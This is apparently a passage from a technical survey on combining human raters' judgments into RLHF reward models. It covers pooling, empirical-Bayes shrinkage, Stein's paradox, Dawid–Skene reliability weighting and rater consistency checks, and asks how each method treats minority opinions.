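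Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour largely a by-product of saving money. For developers who collect several labels per pair, they suggest taking the majority label for each pair before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues say many developers already do this. Taking the majority gives the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat. In the three-answer example, this rule would correctly put $a$ first, but it would not help the low-income students, since it treats an 80% majority and a 51% majority the same. Xiao and colleagues also find that RLHF fails a condition they call group preference matching, which is meant to ensure fairness between subgroups.

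A better defence of pooling applies when raters agree about what is good and differ only in their mistakes. If everyone's choices come from the same Bradley–Terry model, the pooled estimate of a reward gap converges to the true value, and Liu and colleagues give the standard result that its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. In large samples, no other well-behaved estimator is more precise. If some raters are more careful than others, pooling is no longer the most efficient method. It still ranks the answers correctly with enough data, because each rater is more likely to favour the better answer, which gives that answer the higher Borda count.

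Pooling can also work despite some real differences in taste. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling ranks answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent from one answer to the next and have the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. Small differences in raters' stylistic preferences might come close to meeting these conditions. The Pell Grant example does not, because raters' opinions of the aid information vary far more than their opinions of the alternative.

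Pooling raters can make reward estimates much more precise. Suppose all raters share a reward function under which one answer beats another 60% of the time, a reward gap of 0.41. With 20 comparisons from one rater, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.46, larger than the gap itself. The rater would choose the worse answer more often than the better one in 13% of such samples, and equally often in another 12%. Pooling 20 comparisons from each of 100 raters reduces the standard error to 0.046, which makes the order practically certain. A developer who gave every rater an entirely separate reward model would lose all of this added precision, and much of the apparent disagreement between those models would be noise.

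## Separate estimates pulled toward a common mean

Partial pooling reduces the noise in separate estimates by pulling each one towards the average across all raters. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and a short formula gives its size.

### The shrinkage weight

Suppose raters score one type of output for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Rater $i$ has a true mean $\theta_i$, the average score that he or she would give over an endless supply of such outputs. The true means vary from rater to rater around an overall mean $\mu$, with variance $B$. Single ratings also scatter around the rater's own true mean, with variance $s^2$, so the average $\bar y_i$ of $n_i$ ratings has a sampling variance of $V_i = s^2/n_i$. If both kinds of variation are normal, the probability density of $\theta_i$ given the ratings is proportional to

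$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\bar y_i-\theta_i)^2}{2V_i}-\frac{(\theta_i-\mu)^2}{2B}\right).$$

The density falls as $\theta_i$ moves away from the rater's own average, and also as it moves away from the overall mean. At its peak the two effects balance, so that $(\bar y_i-\theta_i)/V_i = (\theta_i-\mu)/B$. Solving for $\theta_i$ gives the estimate

$$\hat\theta_i = \omega_i\,\bar y_i + (1-\omega_i)\,\mu, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{B}{B+V_i}.$$

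The weight on the rater's own average is the between-rater variance divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance of the rater's average. Lindley and Smith derived this weighted average from an exchangeable prior in *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model* (1972). Their example was a field trial in which each variety of a crop has its own true yield. The prior is exchangeable because $\mu$ and $B$ are the same for every variety or, in this case, every rater.

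Now suppose that 80% of the raters belong to a group whose true means average 45, and 20% to a group whose true means average 70. The developer's records do not show which group each rater belongs to. The overall mean is $0.8\times45+0.2\times70=50$. Within each group the true means have a variance of 100, and the gap between the groups adds $0.8\times5^2+0.2\times20^2=100$, so the total variance of the true means is $B=200$. A single rating has a noise variance of 400, so it typically misses the rater's true mean by about 20 points.

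A rater with four ratings has $V_i=400/4=100$, so the weight on the rater's average is $200/300$, or two thirds. If the four ratings average 80, the estimate is $\tfrac23\times80+\tfrac13\times50=70$. With a single rating of 80 it would be 60, and with 100 ratings averaging 80 it would be 79.4.

The developer does not know $\mu$ and $B$ in advance but can estimate them. With four ratings per person, the raters' averages have a variance of about 300. The developer can tell from how much each person's scores vary that noise accounts for 100 of this, which leaves 200 as the estimate of $B$. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the developer would usually set $B$ to zero, which amounts to complete pooling.

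This procedure is called empirical Bayes, because the data supply the prior. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) describes Lindley's objection that a Bayesian has to specify the prior before seeing the data, and that treating an estimated prior as exact ignores the uncertainty about it. In 1981, Lindley and Deely proposed putting a prior on the unknown $\mu$ and $B$ as well, and working out the full posterior. With large groups of raters, ignoring this uncertainty has little effect on the estimates themselves. In simulations by Raj, having to estimate $B$ raised the expected squared error by about 4% with 100 raters and by 0.2% with 1,394. With a panel of a dozen experts, Lindley's remedy would probably be worth the extra work.

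### Stein's paradox

The derivation assumed that the true means come from a common distribution. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that shrinkage can be worthwhile without that assumption. Suppose someone measures $k$ quantities, each with normal error of the same known variance $V$. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, which gives an expected total squared error of $kV$. Stein showed that if $k$ is at least three, another method has a lower expected total whatever the true values are. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, give the example of average heights in the United States, Norway and Japan. Some method beats the sample averages in this way for all three countries together, although none does for one country alone.

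James and Stein published an explicit formula in 1961. Pick any guess $m$ in advance and let $S=\sum_j(\bar y_j-m)^2$. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta_i = m+\left(1-\frac{(k-2)V}{S}\right)(\bar y_i-m).$$

If every true value equals the guess, the expected total error falls from $kV$ to $2V$. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, relate this to the hierarchical model. If the true values come from a normal distribution around $m$ with variance $B$, then $(k-2)/S$ is an unbiased estimate of $1/(B+V)$, and the large bracket estimates the shrinkage weight $B/(B+V)$. But Stein's proof treats the true values as fixed and arbitrary, so a developer who thinks it wrong to treat raters as exchangeable still has a reason to shrink, provided that the total error over all raters is what matters.

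Efron and Morris tested the method on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the share of official turns at bat that produced a hit) over his first 45 turns of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest. Shrinking towards the mean of all 18, with a weight of only 0.21 on the player's own record, cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 on a transformed scale. The shrunken estimate was more accurate for 15 of the 18 players.

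One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was known to be an unusually good hitter. He started the season at .400 and hit .346 afterwards. The shrunken estimate was .290, a little further from .346 than his raw average was.

Stein's theorem applies only to the total expected error, and shrinkage can make an individual's estimate much worse. With 18 players, the expected squared error for one of them can be as much as 4.6 times its value without shrinkage. Efron and Morris recommend capping how far any estimate can move. A cap of about 0.7 standard deviations lowers that worst case to 1.5 times and keeps 80% of the expected reduction in total error. With this cap, Clemente's estimate was .351, but the total error for these players rose to about 5.8. With a looser cap, his estimate was .334 and the total error fell to about 4.5.

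The result is a paradox because the quantities can be unrelated. Vassend and colleagues repeat Efron and Morris's suggestion of adding the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the baseball problem. Suppose 40% of a sample of cars are foreign. The mean of all 19 numbers is about 27%, so shrinkage lowers the estimate for foreign cars. But a statistician who recorded the share of domestic cars instead would lower that 60% too, and the two estimates would add up to less than 100%.

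This is less of a problem when all raters use the same scale. If the developer converts every harm score into a safety score by subtracting it from 100, the rater who averaged 80 now averages 20, and the overall mean is still 50. The new estimate is 30, which is consistent with the old one because it equals 100 minus the earlier estimate of 70. Vassend and colleagues also point out that shrinkage helps little when the true values are far apart. They often will be far apart for quantities as unrelated as batting averages and car sales.

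### Which raters gain

The harm-rating example shows how the gains and losses can fall along group lines. For a rater with true mean $\theta_i$, the expected squared error of the shrunken estimate is

$$\omega_i^2V_i+(1-\omega_i)^2(\theta_i-\mu)^2.$$

Because $\omega_i$ is less than one, the error from noise goes down, but the estimate gains a bias that grows with the rater's distance from the overall mean. With four ratings, the expected squared error is $44.4+(\theta_i-50)^2/9$, compared with 100 for the rater's raw average. This error averages 58.3 over the majority group, an improvement of 42%, but exactly 100 over the minority group, which is no improvement.

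Pulling an individual rater's estimate toward the mean increases its expected squared error when $(\theta_i-\mu)^2$ exceeds $2B+V_i$. Lindley and Smith give the same threshold for the average rater, and note that the average squared distance is about $B$, so the average for a reasonably large group will almost certainly fall below the threshold. In the example the threshold is 500, or 22.4 points from the mean. About 4% of the majority are further away than this, compared with 41% of the minority. The minority's errors also tend to go in one direction. A rater whose true mean is 70, for instance, gets an average estimate of 63.3. This will affect any decision that depends on the gap between the groups.

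### Correcting how raters use a scale

Raj partially pools the PRISM scores with this formula, calling the method PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage). If the shared reward model, built on the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5, scores an answer $r$, the predicted score for rater $j$ is $\alpha_j r+\beta_j$. Raj shrinks the slope $\alpha_j$ and the offset $\beta_j$ separately. With the variances Raj reports, a rater with six scores, the fewest allowed, would keep about 56% of their own offset, and a rater with 144 scores, the most in the data, would keep about 97%.

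Shrinkage reduced the typical prediction error by 8.6% compared with complete pooling, but separate fits alone reduced it by 7.0%. Shrinkage adds more when there are few ratings. Raj estimates that it beats complete pooling once a rater has supplied five ratings, while separate fits need 20 to match it. At about three ratings, shrinkage did worse than complete pooling. This would not happen on average if the variances in the formula were exactly right, so the normal model probably fits badly there. The gain also depends on the test. It was 7.6% when Raj fitted the method to earlier ratings and predicted later ones, and 5.9% when he predicted scores in conversations he had left out of the fit.

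Compared with complete pooling, PEBS gave better predictions for 1,002 of the raters and worse ones for 392, or 28%. Gains and losses varied most among raters with few scores. Raj warns that if such raters come disproportionately from under-represented populations, the method will pull their estimates hardest towards the average. He recommends checking the results for minority raters whenever a decision depends on unusual opinions.

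To find out where the improvement comes from, Raj shuffled the reward model's outputs so that they carried no information about the answers. Shrinking the offsets still reduced the error. With the real reward model, shrinking only the offsets gave a gain of 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for shrinking only the slopes. So most of what PEBS estimates about a person is whether they tend to give high or low scores, which the developer could learn without reading the answers. Recorded characteristics such as age and region explained almost none of these individual differences.

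Raj also proves that PEBS cannot change which answer a rater is predicted to prefer, as long as the rater's slope is positive. If $r(a)>r(b)$ and $\alpha_j>0$, then $\alpha_j r(a)+\beta_j>\alpha_j r(b)+\beta_j$. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope after shrinkage, and it was close to zero. The reward model picked the preferred answer in 68.34% of test pairs both with complete pooling and with shrinkage.

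The same is true after averaging over raters, because the average of the corrected scores is $\bar\alpha r+\bar\beta$, which ranks the answers to a prompt exactly as $r$ does. So if the shared reward model wrongly ranks other content above financial-aid information, as in the Pell Grant example, PEBS will preserve the mistake. A student who prefers the opposite order should have a negative slope, but if that student has given only a few ratings, shrinkage towards a positive average can make the slope positive.

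PEBS also reduced the error by 9.7% on PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Unlike before, correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse, and only the combination helped. On a collection of conversations grouped by author, the gain was just 1.2%. Raj's formula, which uses a small pilot to predict the gain, was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets of numerical ratings. But on MultiPref, where people choose on a five-point preference scale, it predicted an 18% gain and the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj attributes this to the assumption of normal distributions, which does not suit such data.

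PEBS failed badly in some of Raj's tests, but those tests did not involve differences between people. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities, so Raj treated its five scored qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as five "pseudo-raters". He trained reward models to predict coherence, starting from four language models. PEBS reduced the error in coherence scores by 42% with Phi-3, but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. With Mistral-Small the result was inconclusive. When Raj trained the reward models on verbosity instead, PEBS improved the coherence scores and worsened the verbosity scores with all four language models.

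In the two clear failures, the reward model gave nearly the same coherence score to every answer. That is a plausible cause, since nobody can estimate a slope reliably when $r$ barely varies, but Raj presents it only as a pattern. With actual human raters, the method reduced the error for all three reward models on both PRISM and PluriHarms.

Even if the ranking of answers stays the same, the size of the rewards can affect training. Raj trained a Qwen model with proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. With the uncorrected reward, training collapsed once the model's KL divergence from its starting point reached 1.0. With the corrected reward it did not, and the corrected version scored 2.16 points higher on the judge's reward. This supports the claim that the scale of the rewards matters, but not necessarily that each rater's individual scale does. In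 the training objective given earlier, halving every reward has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty for straying from the starting model. A developer might therefore get much of the same stability by rescaling everyone's rewards by one well-chosen factor.

Raj reports a further gain from relabelling the preference pairs with the corrected rewards and training a new model on them. Accuracy on people outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points with one language model and 12.9 with another. But if the new label marks the answer with the higher reward, the uncorrected reward would have produced the same labels for nearly every rater. Most of that gain would then come from relabelling rather than shrinkage.

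### Moral judgments about self-driving cars

An early application of partial pooling to people's values does allow people to rank outcomes differently. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In one scenario, the car can go straight and kill three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a child. By October 2017, the site had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people.

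The model describes the characters in each scenario by 18 features, such as being old, female or a doctor. Respondent $i$ has a vector $w_i$ of 18 weights, one per feature, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the weights for everyone it saves. The probability that the respondent chooses to swerve is $\sigma(u_1-u_0)$, where $u_1$ and $u_0$ are the values of swerving and staying. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, now with personal utilities. The vectors come from a shared normal distribution,

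$$w_i\sim\text{Normal}(w^g,\Sigma^g).$$

Kim and colleagues call the mean $w^g$ the group's norm. The diagonal entries of the matrix $\Sigma^g$ are the variances of each weight between people, and they have the same role as $B$ in the harm-rating example. The off-diagonal entries measure how the weights vary together. Someone who puts a high value on saving infants probably also puts a high value on saving pregnant women, so the model can use evidence about one weight to revise its estimate of the other. This wasn't possible in the harm-rating example, which had only one number per rater.

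Kim and colleagues drew on 10,000 respondents who had each judged at least 13 scenarios. They fitted a hierarchical model to the first eight judgments of between 4 and 128 people and predicted the next five. They compared it with two completely pooled models, one with weights for individual characters and one with weights for the 18 features, and with a model that treated every respondent separately. The hierarchical model and both pooled models became more accurate as the number of respondents grew. The separate model did not, because one person's answers had no effect on anyone else's estimate. Eight choices between two options cannot determine 18 weights, so estimating them requires information from other people. Kim and colleagues found that giving each person individual weights and linking people through the group both improved the predictions.

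They describe a group as a country, a culture or a region with shared customs, but for this test they put all the sampled respondents into one group. The test therefore treats people from anywhere in the world as exchangeable, and it pulls their estimates towards a norm that may not belong to any actual society. They also leave open how to combine the individual weights into a decision for the car.

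### Kempthorne's objection

Lindley and Smith warned that their estimates were suitable only when exchangeability was "practically realistic". In the paper's published discussion, the statistician Oscar Kempthorne asked whether an exchangeable prior could be realistic for schools. He wrote that records showed that schools differ widely and that students of different social and ethnic backgrounds perform differently on tests. Someone could object to treating raters as exchangeable on the same grounds, given how differently the Black and White raters judged the lynching-tree conversation.

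Andrew Gelman has replied that Kempthorne was completely wrong to think that "exchangeable" meant "identical". The more the schools differ, the less the model pulls their estimates together. If the minority in the harm-rating example had a mean of 95 instead of 70, the overall mean would be 55 and $B$ would rise from 200 to 500, which would raise the weight on a rater's own four ratings from 67% to 83%.

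Lindley and Smith cite a study by Novick and colleagues that predicted students' grades in 1969 from 1968 data on their colleges. With all the data, shrinking the colleges' separate regressions towards one another reduced the mean squared error only slightly, from 0.560 to 0.550. With a random quarter of the data from each college, it reduced the error from 0.621 to 0.560. Shrinkage with a quarter of the data therefore predicted grades about as well as separate regressions with all of it, and this did not require the colleges to be identical.

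Gelman is right about the definition, but Kempthorne's point about the records also has merit. If records show which schools do better, the schools' labels are informative, and an exchangeable prior leaves that information out. Lindley and Smith accept this. In a field trial with both control and experimental crop varieties, they would assume exchangeability only within each type. Gelman and Saunders both recommend including such information in the model as a predictor, here the schools' previous records.

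More data cannot reveal a difference between raters that the model's prior rules out. Suppose a new rater joins the harm-rating project and has not yet scored anything. The exchangeable model predicts a mean of 50 for this rater, whichever group they belong to, and would predict the same after being fitted to a million other raters. Even if the developer had recruited the majority in one year and the minority in the next, the year would not affect the prediction, because the model assumes that the order of the raters is irrelevant.

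Assuming a normal distribution adds a restriction that exchangeability does not require. A normal distribution with mean 50 and variance 200 implies that 1.7% of raters have true means above 80. In the example, the real share is 3.2%, since most of these raters come from the minority. More raters would make the estimates of $\mu$ and $B$ more precise, but the fitted distribution would still be normal. The developer could instead use a mixture of two normal distributions, which also treats raters as exchangeable and can fit both groups.

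As *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures* (2013) points out, de Finetti's theorem establishes that some prior adequately represents an exchangeable sequence but gives no guidance about which one. The standard guarantee that beliefs will converge on the truth also covers only data that came from the chosen prior. In the harm-rating example, more ratings from the same person would reduce the damage from a poorly chosen prior. With 100 ratings, the prior moves that person's average of 80 by only 0.6 points, but with four ratings it moves the average by ten, however many other raters there are.

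## Weighting raters by estimated reliability

Partial pooling estimates each rater's own opinion. Another family of methods assumes that every item has one correct label, estimates how often each rater chooses it, and gives more weight to the more accurate raters. These methods work well for questions of fact, but for questions of value they can treat minority opinions as errors and give less weight to the raters who hold them.

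### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene asked how to estimate raters' error rates when nobody knows the patients' true condition (*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, 1979). In their original data, anaesthetists read forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, 2023).

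In the model, each item $i$ has a true category $z_i$, and category $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of all items. Each rater $j$ has a table of error rates, in which $\theta_{j,k,l}$ is the probability that the rater gives the label $l$ to an item whose true category is $k$. Among items of the same true category, the raters' errors are independent of one another. If rater $j$ gives item $i$ the label $y_{ij}$, Bayes's rule gives

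$$\Pr(z_i = k \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}.$$

Working out the probable true categories with this formula requires each rater's error rates, but counting a rater's errors requires knowing the true categories. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so they estimated each from the other in turn. One can start by treating the share of raters who chose a category for an item as the probability that it is the true one. Counting how often each rater gave each label to items in each category then gives a first estimate of the error rates. The formula turns these error rates into new category probabilities, in which the more accurate raters have more influence. The new probabilities give new error rates, and the steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. This is the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure".

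The result can differ from a majority vote. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with three annotators and two categories, the first of which makes up 20% of items. Two annotators choose category 1. They recognise true category 1 items 75% and 65% of the time, but also give that label to 40% and 30% of category 2 items. The third annotator, who is right about 90% of category 1 items and 80% of category 2 items, chooses category 2. The two products are

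$$0.2\times0.75\times0.65\times0.1 = 0.00975 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8\times0.4\times0.3\times0.8 = 0.0768,$$

so the probability of category 1 is only 11%. The rarity of category 1 accounts for part of this, but even if both categories were equally common, the probability would be 34%.

This model still treats the raters as exchangeable. Every rater's error table has the same prior, and raters differ in influence only because of the labels they gave. Pullin and colleagues also describe a completely pooled version, in which all raters share one error table, and a partially pooled version, in which the raters' tables share a distribution. All three models are compatible with exchangeability, but only the completely pooled version gives all raters equal influence.

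### From accuracy to weight

With two labels, the formula reduces to a weighted vote. Call the labels $+1$ and $-1$, and suppose that they are equally common and that rater $j$ is right with probability $p_j$ whichever one is true. A rater who says $+1$ does so with probability $p_j$ if that is the truth and $1-p_j$ if it isn't, so the answer multiplies the odds of $+1$ by $p_j/(1-p_j)$. An answer of $-1$ divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms, and writing $x_j$ for the rater's answer, we get

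$$\log\frac{\Pr(+1\mid x)}{\Pr(-1\mid x)} = \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad w_j = \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}.$$

The best guess is the sign of this sum. Berend and Kontorovich (*Consistency of weighted majority votes*, 2013) credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors when the accuracies are known and the raters err independently. A rater with an accuracy of 0.5 gets a weight of 0, one at 0.6 gets 0.41, and one at 0.95 gets 2.94, so the rater at 0.95 can outvote seven raters at 0.6.

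The developer has to estimate each rater's accuracy. If a rater labels 80 of 100 test items correctly, the 95% interval for their accuracy is about 72% to 88%, which gives weights from 0.9 to 2.0. A rater with a perfect record on a short test would get an infinite weight. Pullin and colleagues report that the EM algorithm often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, so their software adds a prior worth about eight imaginary ratings with 60% accuracy. Ten correct answers out of ten then give an estimated accuracy of 82% and a weight of 1.5. For very small samples, Berend and Kontorovich also analyse a weight of $\hat p_j-\tfrac12$, which can't become infinite but makes less use of a single outstanding expert.

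Reward models can include reliability in a similar way. Liu and colleagues describe several methods that give rater $j$ a parameter $\beta_j$ in the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P_j(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta_j\,(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big).$$

A rater with a large $\beta_j$ nearly always picks the answer with the higher reward, and a rater with $\beta_j=0$ chooses at random. All raters share the same reward function $r$, which replaces the true category.

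### When a dissenter looks unreliable

Suppose five raters judge whether a chatbot's replies are safe. Four of them share a view, but each makes random slips on 5% of replies. The fifth has a different view, which gives the opposite verdict on half the replies, spread evenly over those the four's view counts as safe and those it counts as unsafe. The majority almost always follows the four, so the first round of the algorithm estimates the fifth rater's accuracy at about 0.5. Later rounds do not change this, because the four now have nearly all the influence on the estimated truth. The four end up with a weight of 2.94 each, and the fifth rater with 0.

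When all four call a reply unsafe and the dissenter calls it safe, the raters are split 80% to 20%, but under the model the odds that the reply is unsafe are $19^4$, or about 130,000 to 1. Given enough replies, a minority of two raters out of five would also get no weight. A rater who disagreed with the majority on 60% of replies would have an accuracy of 0.4 and a weight of −0.41, so that rater's "safe" label would count as evidence that a reply was unsafe.

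Passonneau and Carpenter point out that an annotator's labels cancel out of Bayes's rule when they are unrelated to the true category. They present this as an advantage because it removes the influence of people who click at random. But the model cannot distinguish these people from a dissenter whose labels are also unrelated to that category, even if the dissenter has a firm opinion about every reply and would give the same verdicts next month.

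The full model discounts raters who dissent in one direction less heavily, because it has separate error rates for safe and unsafe replies. Suppose the majority calls 20% of replies unsafe, and a stricter rater calls 95% of those and 60% of the others unsafe. This rater also disagrees with the majority about half the time. A "safe" verdict from this rater multiplies the odds that the reply is safe by $0.40/0.05=8$, but an "unsafe" verdict multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by only $0.95/0.60\approx1.6$. The strict rater keeps some influence, mainly by approving replies. The rater's objections, which a developer would probably most want to hear about, have little effect.

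Weighting raters by estimated reliability is appropriate for factual questions. If raters are checking whether a chatbot has named the right president of South Africa, and one of them is wrong on half of such questions, that rater's answers are no better than chance and should get no weight. Even for factual questions, though, the method requires raters' errors to be independent. If four raters share a misconception that affects half the items, the one well-informed rater gets a weight of 0.

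If the question is whether a joke about religion is acceptable, there may be no correct answer against which to measure $p_j$. The algorithm will still produce an accuracy for each rater, but this number measures agreement with the dominant opinion among the raters. Whether it is better described as accuracy or agreement depends partly on whether the developer consults raters for evidence about facts or because they are entitled to a say. Many items involve both. For example, a medical answer can be accurate and still strike some raters as callous.

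The Bradley–Terry version has the same problem, because a rater who matches the shared reward ranking only half the time will get a $\beta_j$ near zero. Liu and colleagues also describe methods that send more comparisons to the raters likely to be most informative. In the formula above, the information a comparison gives about the reward function is proportional to $\beta_j^2$, so a developer using such a method would soon stop asking the dissenter. One refinement lets each rater's reliability vary by type of prompt, since people know more about some subjects than others. This would restore the dissenter's full influence only on subjects where they agree with everyone else.

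A developer who doubts that there is a single truth can instead try to predict what share of people prefer each answer. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to do this as an automated judge. The judge outputs a probability $p$ that a person would prefer the second answer, and receives a reward of $1-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the person did and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is highest when $p$ equals the true share, so the method works even with one label per comparison. With the model Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error of the predicted shares was 0.076, compared with 0.107 for the best prompting method without extra training. However, the preferences in this experiment came from another language model playing randomly chosen personas, so it is still unclear how well the method would learn the preferences of real raters.

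In the five-rater example, the correct prediction for a disputed reply would be that 80% of raters call it unsafe. But careless raters count as much as everyone else in this prediction. If a quarter of a larger pool answered at random, a true share of 80% would appear as 72.5%. To correct this without discounting dissenters, a developer needs a test of reliability that doesn't depend on agreement with other raters.

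### Weighting by consistency

One option is to check whether each rater's answers are consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should do this before aggregating anything, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated.

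They looked for similar behaviour in PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM participant scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, one rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

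It is less clear how common this is in PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues count a person's scores on two similar prompts as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points. They report inconsistency in 19.9% of 683 pairs in their main analysis, but in 54.9% of 43,933 pairs in an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold. The larger set may include different models' answers to a single prompt, which participants had good reason to score differently.

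For PluriHarms, they also compute an inconsistency ratio for each rater. They had three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as child harm and privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each theme in which rater $a$ had scored at least five prompts, the ratio is

$$R_{a,t}=\frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores on the prompts in theme } t}{\text{expected variance of } a\text{'s scores on equally many random prompts}}.$$

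A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across random prompts. Most raters' average ratios were below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters. But the more consistent half gave harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half's, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and mean harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined judgments more permissive rather than adding symmetric noise.

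The 13-point difference is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, though the paper's abstract presents it as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points. The abstract also states that filtering changes the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. This figure seems to come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% probably adds the two together (28 out of 150). Filtering out the less consistent raters would then change about 11% of labels. Some of those changes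 would happen with any half of the raters, since the labels of prompts near the threshold change easily.

Ghafouri and colleagues object that counting all raters equally, which they call treating raters as exchangeable, gives unstable judgments as much weight as consistent ones. They have a good point about cases like the greeting, because even someone who thinks all opinions should count equally has no reason to count a score that doesn't reflect an opinion.

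But the inconsistency ratio measures how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts on the same theme, not whether the rater would give the same score again. A steady rater can have good reasons to score such prompts differently. Suppose there are five prompts about violence and five about money. A strict rater gives 100 to every prompt about violence and 0 to every prompt about money, so their ratio is 0 for both themes. A permissive rater gives 100 to the two worst prompts about violence and 0 to the other eight. Both raters follow a fixed rule and would repeat every score exactly, but the permissive rater's ratio for violence is about 1.7, well above the random baseline.

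Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove raters because they are permissive, which would settle a dispute about harm by excluding one side. But the correlation could also come from raters who score at random. They will average about 50, which looks permissive on prompts that most people put at 70 or 80, and filtering them out would correct a real bias. The correlation alone can't distinguish these explanations, so it isn't enough to decide whether to filter.

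Race, gender, age and political views predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a filter would probably not exclude a disproportionate share of any recorded group. That answers only part of the objection, because strict and permissive raters within the same demographic group can disagree about harm. The ratio is also a poor basis for removing raters entirely, because in the researchers' statistical model, differences between raters account for about 11% of the variation left after the recorded characteristics, and differences between themes account for about half. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

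A better test is to ask each rater some of the same questions twice. They recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The test would flag someone who answers by tossing a coin, but not the dissenter among the five raters. It would miss a rater who consistently misunderstands the instructions, for instance by taking "helpful" to mean only "informative".

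### Changes in one rater over time

Reliability weights also assume that each rater's way of judging stays the same. According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the Dawid–Skene model requires annotators to have "constant behavior". In Dawid and Skene's own data, one anaesthetist assessed the forms three times, several weeks apart, but the analysis did not account for time. If that doctor had become stricter between the first and third readings, the model would have treated the change as random error.

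Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which a participant scored identical answers to identical prompts at least 15 points apart, with an average difference of 35. They attributed 25 of these to participants having no real opinion and 14 to participants forming a judgment on the spot. One participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. But the researchers selected these cases for their large differences, so the cases don't show how often scores change. They also don't show whether tiredness, mood or the time between sessions was responsible.

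Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a framework for studying such causes and suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and approval. If a fraction $f$ of the judgments come from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the comforting reply by $\delta$, the overall probability rises by $f\delta$. With $f=0.2$ and $\delta=0.15$, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. Training can amplify this effect. If the penalty $\tau$ for moving away from the reference model is 0.1, the odds of the comforting reply increase by a factor of $e^{0.12/0.1}$, or about 3.3.

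These numbers are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure the effect in real data. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see a great deal of violent and abusive material. They leave open whether people who compare chatbot answers work under similar strain, and whether it changes their choices. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for comforting replies will grow with exposure to distressing content, but testing it would require records that only the companies have.

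Their distinction between individual and shared changes is useful even without measurements. If raters' moods vary independently and have no average effect on their judgments, the effects mostly cancel in a large sample, but shared effects don't, such as everyone becoming more lenient towards the end of a long shift. Reliability weights could make this worse, because raters who get tired together agree with one another and so appear more accurate than a colleague who has just come back from a break.

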